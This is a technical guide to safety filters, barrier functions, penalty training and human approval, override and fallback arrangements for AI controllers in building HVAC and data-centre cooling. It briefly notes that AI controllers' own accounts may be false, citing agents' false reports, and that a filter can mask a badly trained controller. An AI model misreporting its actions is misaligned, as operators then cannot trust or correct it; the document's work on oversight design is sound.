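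But σ measures how much the networks' forecasts differ, so it can miss errors they share. Ten networks trained on the same data from the same faulty sensor can all make the same wrong forecast. One standard deviation is also a thin margin. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, a command exactly at the threshold would still breach the limit about 16% of the time. Searching up to 100,000 candidates probably makes this worse, because the software usually picks the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use among those that pass the check, and some pass only because their temperature forecasts are too optimistic.

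In early versions, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the commands at all. The conventional sequence had rarely varied its commands, so a network could predict the results quite well from sensor readings alone. A filter that relied on such a network would treat almost every candidate alike. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one command at a time, for example moving a chiller setpoint by 0.5°F, and comparing the predicted change with what engineers expected. They then limited the inputs for each group of predictions to the most relevant commands and measurements. They also trained the networks only on data from the AI controller's operation, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional sequence.

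Choosing the inputs this way sometimes increased the average prediction error, which the researchers accepted. A filter has to predict how the outcome differs between commands, and a model can have a low average error without being able to do that. A building owner should therefore be wary of a supplier who quotes only average forecast accuracy.

### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

Discarding works if the AI controller produces a list of candidates. If it produces a single command, the filter can move that command just far enough to make it safe. Suppose full heat adds 0.8°C per step in the example room, and the AI controller proposes 10%. The forecast is 17.946 + 0.08, or 18.03°C, which is above the floor but leaves almost nothing for error. If the engineer wants a margin of 0.2°C, the lowest acceptable output is

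u = (18 + 0.2 − 17.946) / 0.8 = 0.32

The filter therefore raises 10% to about 32%. It would not change a proposal of 50%. A filter that discarded candidates in steps of 10% would have to choose 40%, which uses slightly more energy.

Control engineers call this method projection. In the notation used earlier for predictive control, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖ subject to f(x, u, d) ∈ X and u ∈ U

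where u_AI is the proposed command and the permitted conditions X already include the margin. With several commands, somebody has to decide what "nearest" means, since the software can't tell whether opening a valve by 10% is a larger change than warming the water by 1°C. On/off equipment is awkward too. If the nearest safe answer is one and a half chillers, the filter has to compare running one with running two.

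The margin covers modest errors in the model. If full heat adds only 0.5°C instead of 0.8°C, an output of 32% leaves the room at 18.1°C, which is still acceptable. But if someone opens a window, which halves the time constant, the same output lets the room fall to 17.85°C. A margin large enough for open windows would waste heat on every night when the windows stay closed, so it would be better to give the filter a window sensor or accept an occasional brief breach.

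A fixed limit, such as the 17°C setpoint floor in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, needs no model, so a bad forecast can't weaken it. A fixed limit is worth keeping alongside the filter, set wide enough that it rarely interferes.

### Slowing down near the limit

Projection lets the room drop straight to the edge of its permitted range in one step. A control barrier condition makes it approach the edge gradually. It uses a function h that is positive inside the limit and zero at it, here h = T − 18. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the version for controllers that act at fixed intervals:

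h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

The number γ sets what fraction of the remaining distance to the limit the plant may use up in one step. Suppose the room starts 0.3°C above its lower limit of 18°C. With γ = 0.5, it must be at least 0.15°C above the limit after one step, which takes 25% heat. With γ = 0.2, it must be at least 0.24°C above, which takes 37%. With γ = 1, it may cool to 18°C, which takes 7%.

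*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that this works. If the condition holds at every step, then after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. Because the starting value is positive and 1 − γ isn't negative, h never becomes negative, so the room never crosses its lower limit.

The proof assumes an exact forecast. If the forecast may be up to w degrees too warm, the engineer can require h(forecast) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now) + w instead. With γ = 1 and w = 0.2°C, this is the same calculation as before and gives 32% heat.

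A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, from every safe state, at least one permitted command satisfies the condition. This is easy to check at the limit itself. At exactly 18°C, the room loses 0.35°C per step and full heat adds 0.8°C, so full heat more than offsets the loss. The command must also affect the temperature within one step. With underfloor heating, the next reading will be almost the same whatever the controller does, so a one-step condition hardly distinguishes good commands from bad ones.

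No fixed w is large enough if disturbances can be of any size. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) therefore replaces the permanent guarantee with a probability of staying safe over a finite time. The chance of a breach grows with the length of that time, so a filter with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach each night has about a 1 in 6 chance of at least one breach over a 180-night heating season. The paper also considers safety only at the moments the controller takes a reading. Not much will go wrong in a room between readings 15 minutes apart, but a coil can freeze in that time, so freeze protection should stay with the freezestat.

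### Keeping a backup plan

A filter that looks one step ahead can still lead a plant into a state from which every later command breaks a limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid this with a filter that accepts a command only if a complete backup plan remains afterwards. They call it a predictive safety filter. For each proposed command, it looks for a series of N commands, u₀ to u_N−1, that solves this problem:

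minimise ‖u_AI − u₀‖
subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for every step i, and x_N ∈ S

S is a set of conditions from which some simple, known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. If a plan exists that starts with the AI controller's command, the filter passes that command through unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the closest command for which a plan exists.

Suppose the filter finds a plan at 9:00. At 9:15, the rest of that plan is still available and ends in S, where the simple controller can take over. So if the model is right, the filter always has at least one safe option. If it can't find a new plan at 9:15, it follows the old one, solving the problem again over the shorter remaining time, and hands over to the simple controller at the end.

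In the example room without a margin, this filter would accept the proposed 10%. The room would fall to 18.03°C, and a step of full heat would then bring it back to 18.48°C. The filter intervenes only when further delay would make recovery impossible.

The building's conventional sequence is the obvious choice for the simple controller, but S may not include every state in which it runs. In the simulated Tokyo office, the sequence let carbon dioxide exceed its limit. An engineer therefore has to find out in which states the sequence keeps the building within limits, for example from BMS records.

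When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits at later steps, because forecast errors build up. A plan might have to keep the room above 18.1°C after one step and above 18.3°C after four. The filter also keeps the plant away from conditions for which there is little data. It then guarantees a chosen probability of staying within the limits, but only if the engineer has described the errors correctly.

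Replanning each time is useful in buildings, where limits often change between day and night. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) notes that a filter of this type can handle limits that change during operation, while barrier functions and precomputed safe sets cannot. Its filter uses a simple analytic model with a conservative margin because the more detailed learned model would take too long to run. Building controllers rarely have that problem because they have minutes between decisions. If computing time does matter, *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) reports an approximation that needed up to 100 times less computing time in a simulated building and controlled the temperature about as well.

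### When the heating is too weak

Now suppose that a boiler has failed and full heat adds only 0.3°C per step. The room settles where heating and losses balance:

0.0125 × (T + 10) = 0.3, so T = 14°C

No filter can keep the room at or above 18°C if the outdoor temperature stays at −10°C, but a one-step filter with a 0.2°C margin won't detect this at first. It raises the proposed heating from 10% to 85%, which keeps the room at 18.2°C, but at the next step even full heat is not enough.

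| Minutes from start | Heating output over the previous step | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.30°C |
| 15 | 85% | 18.20°C |
| 30 | 100% | 18.15°C |
| 45 | 100% | 18.10°C |
| 60 | 100% | 18.04°C |
| 75 | 100% | 17.99°C |

The barrier test at the limit shows the problem immediately, because when it is −10°C outside, a room at 18°C loses 0.35°C per step and gains at most 0.3°C. A filter that requires a backup plan also detects it, since the heating cannot maintain any temperature above the floor in that weather. An engineer can do the same calculation for the coldest expected weather before installing any filter. This heating can hold 18°C only when it is −6°C or warmer outside.

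Predicting further ahead can sometimes prevent the breach. If the weather forecast shows 12 hours at −10°C and then a thaw, with the heating on full, a room that starts the night at 21.4°C will stay above 18°C until morning. A filter that predicts 12 hours ahead could start preheating in the afternoon.

The four methods make different assumptions:

| Method | What the engineer must supply | Assumption about disturbances | How it can fail |
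|---|---|---|---|
| Discard candidates | A forecast for each candidate and an estimate of its uncertainty | The margin covers the error over the forecast period | The networks agree on a wrong forecast |
| Move to the nearest safe command | A model of how each command affects each limited quantity | The margin covers the error over the forecast period | A safe step leads to a state with no safe next step |
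| Barrier condition | A model, and a function h with a safe command available in every safe state | Errors have a known maximum, or the guarantee is only a probability over a finite time | The equipment is too weak or acts too slowly |
| Backup plan | A model that is accurate over many steps, and a set S with a controller that works there | Errors stay within known bounds or follow a known distribution | An unexpected disturbance leaves no valid plan |

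For most buildings, the nearest-command method is a reasonable start for quantities that respond quickly, such as duct pressure. A backup plan is worth the extra work for room temperature in a heavy building, because the last chance to prevent a breach may come hours before the breach occurs.

### Penalties instead of filters

Many learning controllers are trained with penalties for breaching limits instead of using a filter. This approach needs no separate model of the building, and the controller can learn to preheat instead of waiting for a correction. But as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out, a penalty doesn't guarantee that any particular decision will stay within the limits. The size of the penalty also strongly affects the result.

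Sanchez and Cai measured that effect in a simulation of a 100 m² office in Indiana, where electricity cost about three times as much in the afternoon. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning, using several penalties, with constrained learning, which seeks the lowest cost while keeping total breaches under a set allowance. The table gives savings relative to a controller that minimises energy use. One degree-hour is an hour spent 1°C outside the limits.

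| Controller | Cost saving | Breaches in a month (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.01 | 26% | 39 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 26% | 30 |
| Penalty of 1 | 9% | 1.4 |
| Penalty of 10 | 8% | 0.1 |
| Constrained learning, neural network | 12% | 1.1 |
| Constrained learning, linear | 16% | 0.3 |
| Predictive control with a perfect model | 22.5% | 0 |

Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 eliminated most of the breaches but also most of the savings. Constrained learning avoided much of the search for the right penalty, but it still required choosing how many breaches to allow. Training became unstable when that allowance was zero, so the method had to allow a small number of breaches. It also needed more than ten months of training data to produce a reasonable controller. The linear version's advantage over the penalty controllers may come partly from its simpler form, since those controllers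 all used neural networks.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, separate the effect of the limits' form from that of the algorithm. Their November 2026 study uses a detailed simulation of a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. Each controller could treat the comfort limits as soft, by minimising

energy + w × breach

with one of twelve weights w from 0.02 to 2, or as hard, by aiming for no breach at all. The researchers tested predictive control and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. For the hard version, the learning controllers adjusted the weight during training. It rose as long as the expected breaches exceeded the allowance, which was zero, up to a maximum of 100. Predictive control used a fixed weight of 1,000. The results are averages over three 14-day tests outside summer:

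| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Breaches (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control, soft (w = 2) | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, soft (w = 2) | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, soft (w = 2) | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Hard limits raised energy use by 7% in predictive control and by about 30% in reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement learning controllers with hard limits used 11 to 13% more energy than the conventional controller. At a weight of 2, the choice of algorithm changed energy use by at most 2%, so an owner comparing such products should ask about the weight before the algorithm.

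Every "hard" controller still broke the limits. Some tests began with the house outside its comfort range, and the house had no cooling, so some breaches were unavoidable. As a result, the weights in the learning controllers rose to the maximum of 100 in every run, and much of the 30% increase in energy use depends on that choice of maximum. With an achievable limit, the increase might be much smaller. In practice, all of these "hard" limits were very large penalties, and no filter checked the commands afterwards.

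Very low weights had the opposite effect. The optimal policy was then never to turn the heating on, which led to 2,390 degree-hours of breaches. The study covers one house and one climate. It also used perfect weather forecasts, so a real predictive controller would probably breach its limits more.

A filter and a penalty can work together, but the filter can hide how badly the controller has learned. If the AI controller proposes 10% heat all night and the filter keeps raising it, the log of room temperatures shows no breaches. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) recommends reporting breaches both before and after filtering, and testing the controller in simulation with the filter off. A controller that needs correcting on most steps adds little, because the filter is in effect running the building. Engineers can also try to certify the trained controller itself, as *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning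 for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) does.

### A filter protects only its own limit

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, April 2026) describes a heating controller with a "safety filter" that enforces an energy budget rather than a temperature limit. Grid operators sometimes ask buildings to use less electricity for a few hours, and the filter makes sure that the building complies.

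The filter divides the energy left in the budget by the time left, then allows some tolerance above that average:

highest permitted output = (energy left / time left) × (1 + tolerance)

With 6 kWh of the energy budget left for three hours, the average is 2 kW, and a tolerance of 20% allows 2.4 kW. If the learning controller commands 3 kW, the filter reduces it to 2.4 kW. The tolerance is larger when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and it shrinks towards the end of the period. It has to reach zero by the last step, or the building could exceed its budget. The filter doesn't need a model of the room, because it can calculate energy use directly from the commands, so it can guarantee the budget much more firmly than any filter can guarantee the temperature.

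The researchers tested it on a simulated bedroom, using a model trained on one winter's data from a real apartment in Switzerland. The room was supposed to stay between 23.5 and 25°C, an unusually warm range that they chose because the sunny room otherwise needed little heating. In the three-day test, a typical request was to use 30% less energy between 18:00 and 04:00. Over those three days, the filtered controller cut costs by 64.5% and comfort breaches by 45.5% compared with a simple on/off thermostat. Over a month, the results were less favourable:

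| Controller | Breaches (degree-hours) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 97.1 | 134.6 | 40.75 |
| Learning, no grid requests | 75.6 | 68.0 | 21.41 |
| Learning, grid requests, no filter | 100.6 | 63.7 | 18.07 |
| Learning, grid requests and filter | 103.6 | 69.0 | 19.42 |

The filtered controller still halved energy use and cost, but it broke the comfort limits about 7% more than the thermostat. Jüni and colleagues write that the monthly figures confirm the same trends, but this is true of cost and not of comfort. Most of the extra discomfort came from the grid requests, since the filter added only 3 degree-hours.

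An energy cap can also make a temperature floor impossible to hold. In the example room, staying at 18.2°C takes 44% heat, so the room would eventually fall below its floor under a 40% cap, however good the temperature filter was. One filter should handle both limits, or the operator should be able to decline a request on a very cold night. Jüni and colleagues suggest that such requests may be unsuitable in extreme weather.

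### Can a controller learn well under a filter?

A filter prevents a learning controller from trying some commands, so it might also keep the controller from discovering the best ones. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen. Their theorem depends on a set Ω*, the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the plant safe forever. A perfect filter changes every command that could take the plant out of Ω* and leaves all others alone. Under such a filter, the theorem has three parts:

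1. The plant stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
3. If the controller comes within ε of the best possible long-run reward in the filtered environment, then the controller and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof of the third part uses the fact that a perfect filter turns unsafe commands into safe ones and leaves safe ones unchanged. Only safe commands reach the plant, and every safe command can reach it, so choosing the best command through the filter is the same problem as choosing the best safe command directly.

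Mulayim and colleagues' warning about recording commands that were never carried out applies to controllers that build a model of the building's physics. In the theorem, the controller treats the filter as part of the building and learns what happens after it proposes a command, so it can record its own proposal. This works only if the filter stays the same, because a change such as tightening a margin from 0.2 to 0.4°C alters what every earlier proposal would have led to.

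A real building meets few of the theorem's conditions fully:

- Training must start inside Ω*. A building that has cooled over a long weekend may start Monday below its floor, and Oh and colleagues prove that outside Ω* no policy can be certain of staying safe.
- The plant's behaviour must not change over time. Luo and colleagues saw chillers gradually lose efficiency as deposits built up and then recover after cleaning, and sensor readings jumped after recalibration. Engineers can include the season and the weather in the description of the plant's state, but unexpected wear is harder to include.
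- Every possible next state must be safe, however unlikely. For the room with weak heating, an endless spell at −10°C would leave Ω* empty. An engineer has to specify the worst weather and the equipment failures that the guarantee covers.
- The filter must be perfect. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method of computing one doesn't scale beyond six continuous variables, whereas Luo and colleagues described their plant with 50 measurements.
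- The algorithm must explore enough to converge. In the experiments accompanying the theorem, training took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. At five minutes a step, 100,000 steps would take almost a year in a real building.

Those experiments used a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. One filter simulated each proposed command and checked whether the car could still stop safely afterward. With this filter, the car had no collisions in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the trained controllers did at least as well as those without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some collisions, but fewer than the unfiltered methods.

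The results are encouraging, but the first filter could always use stopping the car as a simple backup, because a stopped car stays safe. Buildings lack that advantage, since switching off the heating in January doesn't make a building safe.

The practical advice drawn from the theorem is still reasonably sound. Engineers should train the controller with the same filter that will run in the building, and avoid margins larger than the forecast errors justify. If they do, any savings lost to an imperfect filter come from it restricting the controller more than necessary, which engineers can reduce by improving the model.

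### When no command is safe

Eventually, every command available to a filter will break a limit. When that happens, Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter first follows the rest of its last valid plan. This is sensible for a brief problem, such as the solver running out of time, but a plan made before a boiler failed may be useless afterwards.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the filter another option, which is to accept the smallest breach it can. It works in two stages. The first finds how far the plant must exceed its limits over the coming steps, by solving

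minimise ξ₀ + ξ₁ + … + ξ_N−1 + α × ξ_N

where ξᵢ is the size of the breach at step i and α gives extra weight to the end of the plan. The second stage looks for the command closest to the AI controller's proposal that causes no more breach than this. When a fully safe plan exists, every ξ is zero and the filter works as usual.

Allowing breaches in this way doesn't ensure that the plant gets back within its limits. The researchers therefore make the limits slightly stricter at each later step of the plan and require the plan's final state to move towards a known safe set. They prove that the plant returns to the states from which safe plans exist if the model is accurate and no new disturbance arrives. They tested the method only on small numerical examples, including a simulated vehicle. The method can't bring the room with weak heating back to a safe state while it stays at −10°C outside,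 because no safe set exists under those conditions.

The breaches in the sum need weights that put them on a common scale, because one degree in a bedroom, one degree in a server room and 100 ppm of carbon dioxide aren't equally serious. The filter will breach whichever limit has the lowest weight, so the people responsible for each limit should agree on the weights in advance. Action limits that protect equipment should stay strict at this stage, as they do in Wabersich and Zeilinger's method, so that the filter can't cool a warm room by running a chiller without enough water.

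In the room with weak heating, running the heating on full immediately gives the smallest total breach. Starting at 100% instead of 85% delays the breach from 75 minutes to 90. The filter should also show the operator when the room is predicted to fall below the 18°C floor and by how much. That leaves over an hour to bring in electric heaters, move people or reduce outdoor air to the ventilation minimum. Waiting until the room reaches 18°C to sound the alarm would waste that time.

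Returning control to the conventional sequence, as Luo and colleagues did when the filter rejected every candidate, is a better response if the limits conflict or the forecast is wrong. It doesn't help with a shortage of heat, because the sequence relies on the same failed boiler. The software can help tell these cases apart by comparing each new reading with the forecast from the previous step. If the room has cooled about as much as predicted, the model is probably sound and the least-breach command is worth sending. If the reading has dropped 5°C in 15 minutes, the sensor or the model is probably wrong, and the filter shouldn't choose commands.

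## Human approval, override and return to conventional control

An operator can go and check whether a sudden 5°C drop comes from a broken sensor or a propped-open door, which a filter can't determine. An approval gate holds a command until someone with that knowledge approves it. An override lets a person replace a command already in force, and a fallback returns the plant to the conventional sequence when the AI controller fails or nobody trusts its commands.

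### Which commands should wait for a person

Whether a command needs approval depends on the harm it could do, how easily an operator could reverse it, whether the plant has run that way before, and how long the plant can safely wait for an answer. Some commands cannot wait for approval at all, such as the low-flow stop in the invented office, which has to act at once.

| Command | Harm if it is wrong | Time to reverse it | Time to wait for an answer | Approval |
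|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the chilled-water setpoint by 0.5°C within its range | Slightly warm rooms | Minutes | Hours | None |
| Stop the chiller on a hot afternoon | Hot rooms | 30 minutes | 10 minutes or more | Operator, if the forecast comes within 0.5°C of the room limit |
| Hold the chilled water at 10°C on a very humid day for the first time | Damp rooms, perhaps mould | Hours | Hours | Facilities manager |
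| Stop the chiller because the water flow is too low | Some extra wear | 30 minutes | None | None |

Tying the second row to the forecast means that most chiller stops on mild days need no approval.

Novelty is the hardest of these to judge automatically. One way is to search the BMS records for times when the weather and cooling load were similar, and request approval if the plant has never run with a comparable command. Disagreement among forecasting networks, which Luo and colleagues used to discard candidates, could also trigger a request. An engineer can remove some of these approval requirements as operating records accumulate, but ten good results in April are weak evidence of how the plant will perform in August.

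An approval gate should send the operator only commands that already satisfy the operating envelope. If an operator could waive a limit by pressing "approve", enforcement would depend on that operator's attention at that moment. Changing a limit should remain a separate decision for the person named beside it.

### What a gate has to specify

Suppose that at 15:00 the AI controller proposes to stop the office's chiller for half an hour while electricity is expensive. The warmest room is at 24.8°C and gains 2°C an hour without cooling, so it would reach 25.8°C, just under its 26°C limit. A complete gate for this command could look like this:

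| Question | Setting |
|---|---|
| What does the approver see? | The command, the warmest rooms' temperatures and the time of each reading, the forecast with and without the stop, the nearest limit, and how to undo the command |
| Who may approve? | The operator on duty, or a named deputy if the operator hasn't answered after five minutes |
| When does consent expire? | After five minutes, after one stop, or as soon as the warmest room passes 25.0°C |
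| What if nobody answers? | The request lapses at 15:10 and the chiller keeps running |

The 25.0°C condition matters because the room may warm up while the request is pending. The same half-hour stop would take a room at 25.1°C to 26.1°C. The command checker therefore has to test the command again after the operator approves it, immediately before sending it.

The readings should come directly from the BMS because an AI controller's own account may be wrong, as the Korean agents' false reports showed. The controller's reasons for the command can appear below the readings.

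If nobody answers a request to shut down a chiller, the request can lapse, because leaving the chiller running does no harm and the owner loses only a small saving. If a server room is already warming, though, doing nothing is dangerous, so the approval system needs a prearranged action for when nobody answers, such as full cooling. The controller should never treat a lack of response as approval for an energy-saving command.

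The approval gate also needs a rule for refusals. If an AI controller repeats a refused request every five minutes, a busy operator will eventually approve it without checking it properly. The controller should have to wait an hour, or until conditions have clearly changed, before repeating the request.

### Approving commands or approving an envelope

An AI controller that sends a command every five minutes sends 288 a day. If an operator spent two minutes checking each one, the work would take 9.6 hours a day, which is more than a full shift for one AI controller. Someone would also have to be on duty all night, because the commands continue overnight. Each command would go out at least two minutes late, which is 40% of the five-minute interval.

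*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of oversight "in the loop". It is the strongest form and the slowest, and operators with too many commands to review start approving them without checking. If one command in 1,000 is bad despite satisfying every limit, the operator would spend 67 hours a week looking for about two bad commands.

The alternative is to approve the envelope in advance, let the AI controller act freely inside it, and have people watch for exceptions. The people approving the envelope can take days over it, consult manufacturers and replay old records. But if they fail to anticipate a harm, the envelope will allow it every time, whereas someone reading individual commands might notice it.

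For most buildings, the best arrangement is an approved operating envelope, with human approval required for a few unusual commands. If this produces two requests a day and each gets ten minutes, reviewing them takes 2 hours 20 minutes a week, and each request gets five times as much attention. Bad commands that look routine will still pass, so an engineer should also review a random sample of commands, perhaps 20 a week.

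### How Google moved from advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But the operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

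By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the site. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, and none of them is approval of individual commands:

| When it applies | Mechanisms |
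|---|---|
| Before a command takes effect | Discarding actions in which the AI has low confidence; checking the rest twice, once in the cloud and once on site |
| While the AI is in control | Monitoring the safety limits continuously; keeping the cloud and the site in constant communication |
| When control changes hands | Switching automatically to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit; making the transfer smooth; keeping conventional rules as a backup; letting people override the AI at any time |

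The operators defined the limits that the cloud software checked, so in effect they approved an operating range. Google kept this range narrow at first, giving up some savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Starting with a narrow range was sensible. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system fell back or what the neutral state was.

Reported cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. The comparison is with the same sites' past performance, so other changes may have contributed. The better-known figure of 40%, from 2016, has weaker support. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted it for lacking peer review and reproducibility, and describes a 17.9% cost reduction from predictive control at Google as rigorously documented. Uptime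 Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can save.

Google's current practice is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a system whose recommendations people review and implement, with more automation planned. This contradicts the 2018 account, but the magazine cites no source and may be describing the 2016 arrangement. Neither Google's current data-centre page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, nor *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI control, though both discuss data-centre efficiency. These omissions are weak evidence that Google has stopped using it, because both documents are mainly about energy supply and environmental impact.

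### Honeywell's slower start

Honeywell's Forge Cognition, launched in October 2026, is at roughly the stage that Google's system had reached in 2016. The platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and Climate Control News reports that operators choose the level of oversight and can override the software at any time. But Honeywell's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, told Lichtenberg that the company has not yet made the autonomous mode available. He expects people to stay in the loop for "probably next two to three years", after which each customer will decide when to switch. He also said he wouldn't deploy the agents without Honeywell's control system.

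This caution is reasonable, but a period of years is a poor test of readiness. An owner should decide beforehand what record would justify the switch, such as a full summer and winter in which operators rejected no recommendation on safety grounds. So far there is little evidence about energy performance. At Nvidia's Voyager building, Honeywell has identified potential savings of close to 10% but hasn't yet achieved them.

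Data-centre operators are wary too. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked 613 operators what they would let an adequately trained AI do. 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, but only 31% would let it choose settings such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. The survey didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports of errors in other business software influenced opinion. The answers may therefore reflect experience with chatbots more than with cooling controllers.

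Smolaks (2025) argues in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* that an advice-only system can build operators' confidence, although it saves less than full automation. A trial period of advice is therefore worthwhile, provided operators have time to study the recommendations.

### Do people catch bad commands?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can make an operator approve a bad command at an approval gate. It can also make the operator overlook a problem because the AI controller hasn't flagged it, and an approval gate can't prevent this second error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of error with older automation, in aviation and monitoring tasks.

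The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens also make refusing take more effort, because operators can approve with one click but must fill in a form to refuse. Approving and refusing should take equal effort.

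Skilled operators may show less automation bias than the people in many of these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake or expertise in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker bias or none. An operator who has to deal with complaints when rooms overheat is more like those experts than the online workers.

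Expertise doesn't remove the bias toward accepting an AI's answers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, dermatologists in one experiment became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. An operator who approves hundreds of routine commands a day also has little incentive to study each one. Time pressure may make the bias worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the findings as inconsistent.

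Alarm fatigue is a related problem, in which people respond less carefully to alarms because most of them are false. Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg that 90 to 95% of the alarms in Voyager's security and access-control system were false, and that eight or nine people per shift cleared them. These figures come from a company selling a remedy, and they don't measure how many real alarms people missed. But they show how little information a single alarm can carry when most alarms are false.

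Honeywell reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts at Voyager, but from the BMS, not the security system. If software removed 90% of the false alarms from those 100 and kept every real one, operators would face either 5 real alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, or 10 real and 9 false. That would be a great improvement, but a buyer should still ask how many real alarms the software dismissed.

### Making approval work

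The most useful remedy is to require fewer approvals. If operators have approved every request of a certain kind for six months, either that approval step is unnecessary or they have stopped checking the requests, and the owner should find out which.

At the remaining approval gates, operators need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI controller, such as a second thermometer that it doesn't use. Before they see the controller's proposal, they can also write down what they would do. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes such designs as a way to reduce over-reliance. Writing down an answer first takes extra time, which is another reason to keep approval requests rare.

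Recording the operator's first answer also makes the bias measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure based on cases where a person's initial judgment was right and the machine's wrong advice changed it. At Voyager, operators can open each alarm the AI has classified and mark whether they agree. This record is useful, but the operators see the AI's answer first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent judgment.

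*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases that are known to be wrong. In a building, these could be practice requests that look real but can't reach the plant. A perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence, though. An operator who misses 26% of bad requests still has about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of catching ten in a row. For thirty in a row, the miss rate that gives the same 5% chance is about 10%. The operator also needs to know that refusing a command won't count against them, even if the refusal turns out to have wasted energy.

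People also need practice in running the plant by hand. Automation can erode their ability to catch what a machine misses. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces research on this problem to Bainbridge's 1983 *Ironies of automation*. An operator who has watched an AI controller for two years may not remember how the chillers behave on a hot day. A few hours of manual operation each season, in mild weather and with an experienced colleague present, would help.

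The EU's AI Act takes a weaker approach. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Being aware of the bias probably won't be enough to help an operator who receives 288 requests a day.

### Taking over by hand

An operator should be able to override the AI controller without its cooperation and without giving a reason first. On a BACnet network, the operator can override a single point by writing to it at a higher priority level than the controller uses. But if the operator changes only the chilled-water setpoint, the controller may respond by changing the airflow in a way that counteracts the change. Each plant therefore also needs a single switch that ends AI control of all its points. The equipment interlocks should stay active whether the operator overrides one point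 or the whole plant.

People forget their overrides, and a forgotten setpoint can waste energy for months. Automatic expiry would fix that, but it could also restart a fan while a technician is working on it. It is better to remind the operator every few hours and let only a person release the override. Anyone working inside a machine should also isolate its power, because a software override is no substitute for isolating the power.

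### Fallback, step by step

A failing AI controller may not report its own failure, so the BMS has to detect it. The thresholds below are illustrative:

| Trigger | How the BMS detects it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Broken state limit | Compares readings with the limits | Room more than 0.5°C outside its limit for 15 minutes |
| Stale data | Checks the age of the readings that the AI controller uses | Older than two decision cycles |
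| Lost connection or crashed software | Watchdog timer | 11 minutes without a completed decision |
| No valid command | Counts cycles in which the filter or the checker rejects every command | Two in a row |

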